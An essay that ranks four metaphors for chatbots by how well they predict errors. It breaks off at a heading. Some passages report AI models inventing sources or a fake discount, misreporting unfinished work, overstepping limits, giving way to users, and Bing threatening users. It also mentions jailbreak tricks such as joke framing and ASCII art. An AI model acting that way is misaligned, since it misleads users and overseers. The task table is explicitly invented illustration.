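# Intern, autocomplete, role-player or alien: which metaphor best predicts a chatbot's errors

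## What it means for a metaphor to predict errors

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that holds a written conversation in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report describes these systems' abilities as "jagged" because a system that excels on difficult tests can still fail at some basic tasks. A good answer is therefore only weak evidence that the next one can be trusted.

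People use four metaphors to describe what a chatbot is like. The intern is a quick, eager junior worker who has read a great deal but has little experience. Autocomplete, or the "stochastic parrot", is a machine that continues a text with likely words and has no access to their meaning. The role-player is an actor who speaks as whatever character the conversation calls for. The alien is a capable mind with origins so unlike ours that its strengths and weaknesses may not match human ones.

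Each metaphor implies a different prediction about where a chatbot will go wrong. No known study compares all four directly, but there are narrower tests, some on models and some on people. Interpreting them requires a rough idea of how a chatbot works and what would count as a successful prediction.

### How developers make a chatbot

A language model processes text in tokens, which *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) defines as words, parts of words or single characters. Given any stretch of text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

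Developers begin with pre-training. They feed the network a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. The quantity they push down is the cross-entropy,

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it in light of the earlier tokens, and N is the number of tokens. L would be zero for a model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1.

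The result is a base model. At scale, this simple exercise yields broad knowledge of language and the world, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, but the model needs further tuning to follow instructions accurately. The score on the exercise is also a poor guide to which tasks a model can do. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, an essay from 2023, gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Between the versions with 13 billion and 175 billion weights, L fell from 1.97 to 1.73, which roughly means giving the correct next token a probability of 17.7% instead of 14%, while accuracy on three-digit subtraction rose from 9.2% to 94.2%.

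Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, reward the answers that human raters prefer and, for mathematics and code, reward answers that a program can check. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model family of that name, describes three stages of training for the base model, followed by fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The later steps alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the common view of these steps as a filter over an unchanged core. An assistant's errors may therefore differ from those of its base model.

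To produce an answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In practice, it reshapes the model's probabilities and samples from them. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) stresses that it does not simply take the likeliest token each time. The best-known control is the temperature T. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, hypothetical probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three candidate tokens become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. The same question can therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next, so "the model fails at this" properly means that it fails in some share of repeated attempts.

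A chatbot's errors also depend on whether it writes out intermediate steps and which tools it can use. Many recent systems write out such steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A system that didn't write out steps answered "sugar cube", while another that did considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose the coffee bean. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as search engines, databases and code. The model's output then includes a request to the tool, and the surrounding software feeds the result back in as more text. Lin cites GeneGPT, which links a language model to genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics tasks, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.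 Whether a chatbot fails at genomics questions can therefore depend on its tools, so a fair test of any metaphor has to specify the whole system, including the tools it had.

### What people carry over from a metaphor

A metaphor explains one concept in terms of another. Bullock, Landay and Bernstein (2026) remark in *Comparing Design Metaphors and User-Driven Metaphors for Interaction Design* that all metaphors are somewhat incorrect, since otherwise they would be exact definitions. It is therefore more useful to ask which features of one concept people apply to the other.

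Gentner and Gentner (1983) gave an influential answer in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*. When a teacher says that the atom is like the solar system, students transfer the relations between things (the small bodies revolve around the big one, which attracts them) but not the sun's properties, such as being yellow and hot. Relations that form a connected system, such as those linking mass, attraction and orbit, transfer more readily than isolated ones. Each transfer is tentative, and students still have to check it against what they know about atoms.

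Some predictions drawn from a metaphor fail. Human learning, as a metaphor for how neural networks learn, suggests that a network should benefit greatly from a curriculum that puts easy material before hard. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* still prefers this metaphor to statistics, although by 2023 its author had yet to see a convincing demonstration of that benefit.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) relays a warning from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that talk of "alien intelligence" can mislead the public and even scientists. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) argues that human-like chat interfaces hide crucial differences between people and language models, and that a good metaphor should signal how the system is likely to fail. Both arguments depend on metaphors changing the conclusions people draw, as well as the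 words they use.

Gentner and Gentner tested that presupposition on electricity. A battery drives current round a circuit and a resistor impedes it. Adding a second resistor beside the first gives the current two routes, so more current flows. People who picture water in pipes often get this wrong, because they see two obstacles where there was one. People who picture a moving crowd see two gates side by side, with twice as many people getting through. The water picture works better for batteries, because two tanks at the same level give no more pressure than one, just as two batteries side by side give no more voltage than one. A crowd contains nothing that behaves much like a battery.

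The experimenters gave circuit problems to 36 students who knew little physics, then asked how they had pictured electricity. Seven had pictured a flowing fluid throughout and understood how water behaves, and eight had pictured moving objects. As the metaphors implied, the fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse. The pattern was statistically significant (p < .05), but the sample of 15 was small and the students had chosen their own metaphors, so something else about them could explain part of the difference.

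### Fit to the model and help to the user

A metaphor can predict errors in two senses. Fit to the model is how well the errors that the metaphor implies match the errors the model makes. Help to the user is how much better a person predicts or catches errors after hearing the metaphor. Good fit to the model does not necessarily mean that the metaphor helps the user.

Gentner and Gentner's second experiment is a reason to doubt that. They taught 18 students one of three analogies for electricity, each from a single page of text. One compared the battery to a water reservoir. This analogy fits very well, because stacking two reservoirs doubles the pressure and setting them side by side leaves it unchanged, as with the voltage of batteries. The reservoir group should therefore have excelled at battery problems. On the voltage of two batteries side by side, it got 40% right, against 64% for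 the crowd group and 33% for a group whose battery was a pump, and none of these differences was significant. The reservoir group had also answered only 35% of the questions about water itself correctly, so the students could not apply to batteries a distinction they had not understood in water.

The same experiment may also contain an example of the opposite case. In the crowd version, the battery was a loudspeaker urging on a crowd of mice, which gives no clear rule for combining batteries. Yet when the students marked their answers on numerical scales, 86% of the crowd group got the side-by-side batteries right, against 33% of the pump group and 20% of the reservoir group. The difference was significant and surprised the experimenters. But these percentages represent only six of seven people, two of six, and one of five, so they are weak evidence.

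Comparing a chatbot to an alien might be accurate, but it would tell users little about what errors to expect, because they have no experience with aliens. An inaccurate metaphor can still help. Calling a chatbot a compulsive liar is a bad fit, since mistakes such as a botched multiplication don't benefit anyone the way a lie benefits the liar. But users who were told this would probably check everything and so catch more mistakes. They would also waste time on sound answers and reject some of them, so a measure of help has to count right answers rejected as well as wrong answers accepted.

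Whether a metaphor helps users has to be tested on people, because good information about a system, or even a good system, does not automatically improve what its users do. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone beat a control group of physicians by 16 points on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians with access to GPT-4 beat that group by only 2 points, a difference that was not significant. In a later trial with the same cases and scoring, doctor and machine first made separate assessments, and the machine then wrote a synthesis of the two. Accuracy rose to 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Lin credits the gain to the changed workflow.

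### Six tasks and a ranking score

Fit is easier to measure, as long as someone turns the metaphor into definite claims. This report uses six tasks throughout, some that people find easy and some that they find hard.

The table rates each task's risk by its human difficulty, a rough guess at the share of people who would fail it. This rule stands in for a metaphor but doesn't fully describe any of the four. The ratings and outcomes are invented.

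| Task | What counts as a failure | Risk by human difficulty (6 = highest) | Invented outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a word | A wrong count | 1 | Failed |
| Citing a source for an obscure claim | A source that does not exist or does not support the claim | 4 | Failed |
| Multiplying two four-digit numbers without tools | Any wrong digit | 3 | Passed |
| A competition mathematics problem | A wrong answer or an invalid proof | 6 | Passed |
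| Keeping a right answer when the user objects | Giving up the answer though the user offers no new evidence | 2 | Passed |
| A day-long software job with loosely stated limits | Unfinished or broken work, or finished work that oversteps a limit | 5 | Failed |

A fabricated source in the second task would be a confabulation, meaning a fluent false statement that shows no sign of doubt. Many writers call this a hallucination.

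The ranking score works on pairs. Take one task that the model failed and one that it passed, and ask whether the rule rated the failed one riskier. Do this for every such pair. A hit counts 1, a tie counts ½ and a miss counts 0:

score = (hits + ½ × ties) / (failed tasks × passed tasks).

A score of 1 means that every failed task was rated above every passed one, and 0 means the reverse. Random ratings score 0.5 on average. This score is also called the area under the ROC curve.

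Three failures and three passes make nine pairs. Letter counting, with a risk of 1, ranks below all three passed tasks and scores 0. Citing a source (4) ranks above multiplication and keeping a right answer but below the mathematics problem, so it scores 2. The software job (5) scores 2 for the same reason. The total is 4/9, or 0.44, slightly worse than chance.

Suppose the developer gives the model a tool that counts letters, and the first outcome changes from a failure to a pass. Two failures and four passes make eight pairs, and the rule gets six of them right. The score rises to 0.75, although the metaphor is the same. Six tasks are too few to settle anything, because with three failures and three passes, a random ordering gets a perfect score one time in 20. The tasks illustrate the reasoning, and the evidence has to come from studies with hundreds or thousands of items.

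The compulsive liar metaphor also gets a score, exactly 0.5, because a user who distrusts every answer equally rates all six tasks the same, making every pair a tie. That distrust may help the user catch errors, but it doesn't show which tasks are more likely to contain them.

The score covers only the order of the risks, not how often the model fails, how much harm a failure does or what form it takes, so a metaphor that predicts a missing citation scores the same as one that predicts an invented citation. The score also depends on who does the rating, because people may draw different predictions from the same metaphor. One manager would picture an eager intern who gives way as soon as a client objects, while another would picture a bright graduate who stands firm. Raters have to write down their ratings before anyone looks at the outcomes, because people can make almost any failure fit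 almost any metaphor afterwards.

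## Metaphors taken from minds: the intern and the alien

Interns and aliens both have minds, so a user who compares a chatbot to either can try to predict its behavior from what it knows and wants. The two metaphors differ in how closely its knowledge and aims should resemble ours. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, has recommended both and has changed his advice as models improved.

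### Mollick's argument and its revisions

A Microsoft article about Mollick's appearance on the company's WorkLab podcast says that generative AI is good at writing, making art and analysing the interpersonal dynamics of a meeting, but struggles with some work that people have long left to computers, such as advanced mathematics. Comparing it to a person therefore predicts its strengths better than comparing it to an ordinary program. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, quotes Mollick as saying that treating AI like a person gets you "90% of the way there", although you have to remember that it is a software process.

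The 90% is a figure of speech. The argument shows that a person is a better guide than conventional software, but not whether a person is a good one. The mathematics example is also dated. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* recommends reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, for mathematics, science and engineering.

Mollick introduced the intern metaphor in May 2023 in *On-boarding your AI Intern*, a post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He described chatbots as "weird, somewhat alien interns" that work infinitely fast and sometimes lie to make you happy. He advised users to give them context, point out their mistakes and ask them to do better, and to spend at least five to ten hours learning where they are useful. He expected very few tasks to be safe to hand over without checking. Some of his advice doesn't fit a human intern. He told users to ask for fifty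 slogans at once, because the system never gets discouraged, and not to rely on its own account of what it can do. In a footnote, he called the intern a very loose analogy that offers guidance on how to work with AI. He was mainly trying to change people's habits, since his students often gave up after seeing one invented citation.

By March 2024 Mollick was putting more weight on how strange AI is. Willison (2025), a software developer who collects remarks about AI on his blog, quotes him as writing that AI is easiest to work with if you think of it "like an alien person rather than a human-built machine". In an interview with Coaching for Leaders (2024) that month, Mollick asked what to do with a system that can write a great sonnet but can't write a 25-word sentence. A manager wouldn't expect that combination from an intern. He advised using the system enough to learn its "jagged frontier",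 the uneven boundary between what it does well and what it does badly.

In November 2024, One Useful Thing's *Getting started with AI* replaced the intern. Mollick now thought the analogy led people to use AI in very constrained ways, and that recent models were probably much better than any intern they would hire, "but also weirder". He proposed an infinitely patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations and comes highly recommended, but whose actual abilities are unclear. "New" and "coworker" are the human parts of this description. A new colleague needs a precise brief, so the user should ask for a report that might convince a particular kind of dean to fund remote learning, rather than a report on remote learning. The user should also talk with the AI as they would with a coworker, preferably about a subject they know well enough to spot mistakes. Forgetting and infinite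 patience are the alien parts. Because the AI forgets, the user has to supply the background again in each conversation, but because it is patient, the user can ask for 30 ideas instead of five.

The post's main example is apparently the trial Lin describes, in which GPT-4 did better alone than doctors did with its help. Many of the doctors typed in narrow questions, as they would with a search engine, and only a fraction pasted in the whole case history. This suggests that a poor metaphor can lead people to underuse a good system. But the trial compared doctors with and without GPT-4, not doctors who had different metaphors in mind, so it can't show that a coworker is a better metaphor than an intern.

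### Employees in the developers' guides

Developers still compare their models to staff. In 2024, Anthropic's *Be clear & direct* told users to think of its chatbot Claude as a smart but new employee with no context beyond their instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, compares Claude to "a brilliant but new employee who lacks context on your norms and workflows". Anthropic also recommends testing instructions by showing them to a colleague who knows little about the task, on the grounds that if they confuse the colleague, they will confuse Claude too.

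Anthropic's *Be clear and direct*, a 2025 version of the guide, includes one problem that this test would catch and one that it would miss. In the first example, a user asked for a marketing email about a product's new features without naming them, and Claude made up details, including a 20% discount. A colleague would have noticed that the request was incomplete. In the second, a user asked Claude to remove all personally identifiable information from customer feedback, and it left in a customer's name. Most colleagues would have understood that request. Anthropic chose these examples as demonstrations, so they don't show how often either mistake happens.

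OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* compares a reasoning model to a senior coworker, who can take a goal and work out the details, and a GPT model to a junior coworker, who does best with explicit instructions. OpenAI also claims in *Reasoning best practices* that reasoning models often ask clarifying questions before they guess. If so, whether a chatbot invents a discount depends on the model as well as the request.

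OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to a newer family of models, calls GPT-6 Astra "a more effective collaborator" but mostly lists observed behaviours. Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question. Unclear guidance in a file can make it pause early, it may test small code changes more than necessary, and its messages to other AI agents may contain spacing errors. Imagining a cautious coworker might help someone predict the excessive questions, but not the spacing errors. OpenAI advises developers to evaluate the guide's suggested instructions on their own model and workload.

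### What an intern would get wrong

The intern metaphor implies four predictions about a chatbot's errors. Interns have little experience, so they should make more mistakes on tasks that people find harder. They are new, so they make mistakes when nobody has given them the context. They want to please, so they may invent a source or report unfinished work as done. They also learn, so they should not repeat a mistake after someone corrects it.

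Inexperience and eagerness lead to different rankings of the six tasks. In the table, the inexperience ratings are the human-difficulty ratings given earlier. The eagerness ratings are a rough judgement of how strongly each task tempts someone to please the user rather than tell the truth.

| Task | What an intern might do wrong | Risk from inexperience (6 = highest) | Risk from eagerness (6 = highest) |
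|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a word | Very little | 1 | 1 |
| Citing a source for an obscure claim | Invent a source to avoid returning with nothing | 4 | 5 |
| Multiplying two four-digit numbers without tools | Get a digit wrong | 3 | 2 |
| A competition mathematics problem | Fail to solve it, and perhaps bluff | 6 | 3 |
| Keeping a right answer when the user objects | Give way to someone more senior | 2 | 4 |
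| A day-long software job with loosely stated limits | Overstep a limit nobody explained, or claim to have finished | 5 | 6 |

The inexperience ratings scored 0.44 on the invented outcomes used earlier. The eagerness ratings ranked citing a source and the software job as more likely to fail than all three passed tasks, so they got six of the nine pairs right and scored 0.67. Neither score is evidence about real chatbots, but together they show that "think of it as an intern" can lead to a score below or above chance, depending on which trait the rater has in mind. Both sets of ratings ranked letter counting as the least likely to fail, so both would fit poorly with a chatbot that regularly miscounted letters but solved competition problems. Later sections cover tests of whether models fail where people do.

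The intern metaphor is most clearly wrong about learning. An intern who learns that the firm never cites blogs will still know it the next day. The Microsoft article recommends pointing out errors so that the AI "can learn and improve". This can work within a conversation, because the correction becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next answer. But the correction doesn't change the model's weights, so it is lost in a new conversation unless the surrounding software saved it and feeds it back in.

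Correcting the chatbot also helps only when the user is right. A system that changes its answer whenever someone objects will get worse after a mistaken correction. The user can't fix this by being a more demanding manager.

The intern metaphor is also misleading about shame. An intern caught inventing a source has a reputation to protect and will probably check the next one carefully. A chatbot may produce an apology that sounds just as sincere, but that is no reason to trust its next citation. Interns also get tired, so a manager would expect the fiftieth slogan to be worse than the fifth. Mollick assumes that a chatbot won't tire when he advises asking it for large quantities.

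### What an alien would get wrong

Under the alien metaphor, a chatbot's abilities need not come in human combinations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* refers to the philosopher Aaron Sloman's idea of a space of possible minds, some of which may be very different from ours. Familiar analogies from behaviour might be unreliable for such minds. A user who took this seriously wouldn't assume that a chatbot that writes a good sonnet can also write a sentence of a given length.

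*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, makes a more detailed case without using the word "alien". Schneier and Sanders write that human mistakes usually come at the edges of a person's knowledge. These mistakes cluster, so someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others and is also likely to answer "I don't know" to some calculus questions. Fatigue and distraction make mistakes more common. Institutions have adapted to these patterns. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers, and hospital staff count the instruments after surgery.

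Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random times and spread them more evenly across topics than people do. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They also argue that models state falsehoods as confidently as truths.

This difference would affect how people check answers. Suppose a person and a chatbot each answer ten calculus and ten geography questions, and each gets eight of the 20 wrong. The person's mistakes are all in calculus, while the chatbot makes four in each subject. After finding one of the person's calculus mistakes, a checker has a 7 in 9 chance (78%) of finding another in the next calculus answer, and can trust the geography answers. After finding one of the chatbot's calculus mistakes, the chance is 3 in 9 (33%) for another calculus answer and 4 in 10 (40%) for a geography answer,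 so the checker has little idea where to look next.

If errors are spread evenly, all six tasks carry the same risk, so the ranking score is 0.5, as it was for the compulsive liar. Schneier and Sanders do predict the form of the errors. A chatbot would present an invented source as confidently as a real one, and it wouldn't sound less confident as the mathematics got harder.

The article also lists errors that are more humanlike than they first seem. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, as they can in an opinion poll. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Some of the best ways to make a model disobey its developer resemble tricks that people use on each other, such as claiming that a request is a joke. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in ASCII art (pictures made of typed symbols), would never work on a person.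 The article is a January 2025 essay with no measurements of its own, so its claim that errors hardly cluster is a hypothesis to test.

### Does the alien metaphor predict anything?

One could object that the alien metaphor only rules out human projection, the assumption that whatever predicts a person's success or failure also predicts the model's. It doesn't predict which of the six tasks is riskiest, and it can fit almost any result afterwards. A chatbot can seem alien both when it fails at counting letters, which people find easy, and when it solves a competition problem, which people find hard.

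But ruling out human projection has a testable consequence. If a model's errors have nothing to do with what people find difficult, ratings of how hard people find each task should score about 0.5 at predicting those errors. A score of 0.9 across thousands of tasks would count against the metaphor, and so would 0.1, because the model would then tend to fail on the tasks people find easier.

The metaphor predicts more if "alien" means a mind that doesn't share our unstated assumptions. The risk of error then rises with how much the task leaves unsaid. The software job would be riskiest because its limits are only loosely stated. Citing a source would come next, since people rarely say that the source must exist. Keeping a right answer when the user objects would be third, since the user doesn't explain that an objection without evidence shouldn't count. The counting and mathematics tasks would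 be safest because they specify exactly what the user wants.

This resembles the intern's lack of context, but while an intern doesn't know the firm's rules, an alien might also lack knowledge that everyone at the firm takes for granted. Schneier and Sanders write that if you use a model on a business problem, you need to be sure not only that it understands what makes a product profitable, but also that "it won't forget what money is". Anthropic's colleague test can't reveal these gaps, because the colleague fills them in without noticing.

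Defenders of the alien metaphor can also reply that it implies that users should test the chatbot on each task before relying on it. This is close to Mollick's advice, but thorough testing takes many trials. If a chatbot passes n independent trials of a task without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 26% after ten straight passes, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%.

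Testing also works better for some patterns of error than for others. Mollick's jagged frontier is irregular, but users can learn its shape. If errors are random, ten hours of use will show roughly how common they are but not where to expect them. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. Suppose a chatbot gets a yes-or-no question wrong in 20% of attempts, independently each time. The majority of five answers will then be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the chatbot has a stable gap in its abilities, all five answers will probably be wrong, and their agreement will make the user more confident in the mistake.

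Testing reduces human projection but doesn't eliminate it, because users can't test everything and still have to decide which new tasks are similar enough to the ones they have tried. They will usually judge similarity by human standards, which is why a good sonnet seemed like evidence that a chatbot could write a 25-word sentence.

### Predicting a system from its beliefs and aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for treating some systems as if they had minds, a strategy he called the intentional stance. You work out what the system should believe, given the information it has, and what it should want, then predict that it will do whatever would best achieve its aims if those beliefs were true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains that it is often easier to predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing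 its computations. The program doesn't need to have real desires for this to work. Dennett applied the strategy to people, animals, machines and hypothetical aliens, so a strange mind can still be predictable if its aims are known and it pursues them rationally.

The intentional stance predicts some chatbot errors better than others. If a chatbot aims to please the user, we would expect it to invent a source on request or abandon a right answer when the user objects. But when given a word, a chatbot with that aim should count the letters correctly. The intentional stance assumes rational behaviour, so it can't predict mistakes, such as miscounting letters, that come from how the system processes text. Dennett held that when a system malfunctions, we have to look at its design or physical workings instead.

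A chatbot's aims are also harder to identify than a chess program's aim, which is to win within the rules. A chatbot might seem to want to please the user, to be correct or to follow its developer's instructions, and each aim would predict a different response to a mistaken objection. A user who decides which aim applies only after seeing the response can explain the response but has not predicted it.

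Critics of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that aren't human, worry that people forget the comparison is only a metaphor. Ball (2026) describes an example in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*. In January 2026, major news outlets reported that xAI was fixing the safeguards of its chatbot Grok, after people had used it to generate sexualised images of women and underage girls. xAI had issued no such statement, and the outlets had relied on a post that Grok generated when a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology".

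Ball's other example is a lawsuit in which publishers accuse Google of training its chatbot Gemini on their books without permission. Their complaint quotes Gemini saying that its training data included a particular novel. A person usually knows whether they have read a book, but on the prevailing view a model has no access to its training data after training, so that answer is weak evidence. A law firm for the publishers replied that the case also relies on Gemini's word-for-word reproduction of passages.

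The intern metaphor makes both mistakes tempting, because a real intern's apology or admission would be informative. Mollick warned users not to trust the intern's description of its own abilities, but they have to remember that warning while using a metaphor that suggests the opposite. Remembering the warning may not be enough. Jim Everett, a psychologist whom Ball interviewed, says that even people who know the risks can be "lulled into a false sense of security" because the systems are good enough at many tasks.

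Some human traits may matter more than others for this kind of trust. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who attributed more knowledge, memory and reasoning to ChatGPT were more likely to accept its advice, while those who attributed more emotions and feelings to it were slightly less likely to. Mollick's change from an intern to a highly recommended coworker may therefore have a drawback, because people expect to check an intern's work but might not check a capable colleague's. The study measured people's existing beliefs and didn't give them different descriptions of ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the change would make users less careful.

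## Metaphors taken from training: autocomplete and the role-player

The autocomplete and role-player metaphors are based on how developers make a chatbot, while users who think of it as an intern or an alien tend to predict its behavior from what it knows and wants. A base model learns to continue text, so someone who thinks of a chatbot as autocomplete expects it to produce likely words. Someone who thinks of it as a role-player also expects likely words, but thinks they depend on who seems to be speaking.

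### The stochastic parrot as a warning

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They distinguished form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which connects those marks to something outside language. Training text contains only form, so they concluded that a model trained on it has no access to meaning, and that its output seems coherent because readers can't help looking for an intention behind fluent words.

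Bender's lecture *ChatGP-why* (2023) illustrates this with a thought experiment that she and Alexander Koller published in 2020. An octopus observes the messages between two people, A and B, without seeing anything they write about. It learns to answer A in B's place and does well enough with small talk about a sunset. Then A writes that a bear is attacking and that A has only a stick, and asks what to do. Bender generated the octopus's replies with a demonstration of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

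The thought experiment suggests that a chatbot will fail when the right answer depends on the world. But people have written a lot about bears, so a system could produce good advice from text alone, whether or not it understands the advice in Bender's sense. One bad reply from GPT-2 is also weak evidence about current chatbots.

The 2021 paper was mainly about the risks of building ever larger models, including their energy use, the prejudices in text from the web, and datasets too large for anyone to document. Several of the risks came from readers trusting fluent text. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation system translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. When people asked Bender how it felt to see the paper's predictions come true, she answered that they had been warnings rather than predictions.

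A warning can identify failures that would do harm without ranking tasks by how often the system will fail. Bender also argued that a language model used for search may be more dangerous when it is 95% accurate than when it is 70% accurate. That makes sense if people check a more accurate system less. Suppose users check every answer from the 70% system and catch nine mistakes in ten. Of 100 answers, 30 are wrong and users miss three. If they stop checking at 95%, they miss all five mistakes. The parrot metaphor may therefore help users by prompting them to check answers, even if it fits the model poorly.

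The paper did make one testable claim about errors. Bender and colleagues pointed to studies in which language models had passed tests of understanding by using accidental cues in the questions. If a chatbot works this way, changing the cues without changing the problem should make it fail.

### Three readings of autocomplete

"It's just autocomplete" can be a claim about the training objective, the mechanism inside the model or the limits of what it can do. People often switch between these claims without noticing, although each implies different errors.

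The autocomplete metaphor correctly describes the training objective of base models, which developers train to lower the cross-entropy L. This implies that they will be worse at facts that rarely come up. Suppose a common phrase occurs once in every 1,000 tokens, and training raises the probability of the token that completes it from 0.5 to 0.6. L falls by ln(0.6/0.5)/1,000, or about 0.00018. Now suppose an obscure fact occurs once in a billion tokens, and training raises the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.9. L falls by only ln(0.9/0.01)/1,000,000,000, or about 0.0000000045. The small improvement on the phrase lowers L about 40,000 times as much as learning the fact does. A base model will therefore learn what citations look like long before it learns which obscure ones exist.

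As a claim about the mechanism, "autocomplete" means that the model matches the surface of a text to similar texts it has seen. Such a model would fail when a detail of a familiar problem is changed, because the changed problem still looks like the original. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions that language models sometimes give bizarre answers to altered versions of well-known riddles, as this reading predicts.

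Training a model to predict text doesn't determine which mechanism it learns. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model that only remembered products from its training text would fail on most of them, while one that had learned a method of multiplication could predict them all. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The network first memorised the training examples and failed on new sums. Much later it began to get new sums right, and the researchers found that it had learned to add by turning numbers into rotations around a circle. The network was tiny and had a single task, so the result shows only that training on prediction can produce a general method. A large model may use general methods for some tasks and surface patterns for others.

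"Autocomplete" implies that a model can only recombine what people have already written, so it should fail at competition problems that need a new idea, however much text it has seen. That limit doesn't follow from training a model to predict text, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of a list where each entry gives a product and then its two prime factors. Someone can write "8,633, 89, 97" by choosing the primes and multiplying them, but a model that sees only "8,633" has to factor it to predict the rest. Training therefore rewards an ability that the writer may not have.

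Yudkowsky's example shows that a claimed limit on models' abilities needs its own evidence. It doesn't show that models can factor large numbers, because an objective can reward an ability that training never produces. Defenders of the parrot metaphor could answer that the gap between form and meaning limits models, since more text only adds more form. But their argument is about understanding, and anyone can check whether a model's factors are correct without deciding whether it understands what a number is.

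### What post-training changes

A common objection to the autocomplete metaphor is that developers now train chatbots with rewards as well as text prediction. If many people have written the same wrong solution to a mathematics problem, a base model scores well for predicting it, but a model gets no reward for that solution when a program checks the answer.

Defenders can reply that post-training starts from a text predictor and may change it only partly. One common method rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. If p₀(y) is the earlier probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

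p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

The symbol ∝ means the values still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the earlier model gave a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1, and the right answer earns a reward of 1 while the wrong one earns 0. With β = 0.5, the probability of the right answer rises to 45%, so the model is still wrong more often than right. With β = 0.1, it rises to over 99.9%. Real training may not reach the best result, and some developers use very weak penalties or none. Still, the formula shows why both sides are partly right: the earlier probabilities continue to affect the answer, but a strong enough reward can outweigh them.

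The evidence on real models is also mixed. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file, much as a base model might. In another test, a user said they would flip a coin to choose between a probability problem and a harmful request, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's sentence. It chose the side that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other side 1%. Across 50 versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. Marks and colleagues therefore reject the strict view that a post-trained model is still only a predictor.

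They also cite conflicting studies of whether post-training teaches new skills. In one, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training data. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

The autocomplete metaphor is more useful for some tasks than others. A program can easily and repeatedly check a multiplication or the final answer to a mathematics problem, so training can correct answers that look likely but are wrong. Checking whether an obscure source supports a claim takes more work. Such errors should therefore last longer in citations than in mathematics, although this is inferred from the training methods and not measured.

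### From one character to many

In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus posted an essay, "Simulators", on the forum LessWrong. It distinguished the model, which it called a simulator, from the characters in the model's text, which it called simulacra. Just as the laws of physics can produce people without having their aims, a model could write a liar's words without having any wish to lie.

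*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses this to explain chatbots. A developer can begin a conversation with hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then something such an assistant might say. The user's messages also become part of the text, so the user can change the character without meaning to. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love to others. The training text contains many stories about rejected lovers and rogue AIs, and a conversation that resembles one of them can lead the chatbot to say what those characters say.

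Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is closer to an improviser than to an actor who has studied one part before the performance, because the start of a conversation leaves many characters possible and each new line rules some out. They call this range of possible characters a superposition, which here means a probability distribution.

They focused on base models and wrote that it was unclear how post-training affects the metaphor. This matters because developers use post-training to make one character much more likely than the others. A chatbot that behaves like an improviser before post-training may afterwards behave more like an actor who has played the same part for years.

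### The game of twenty questions

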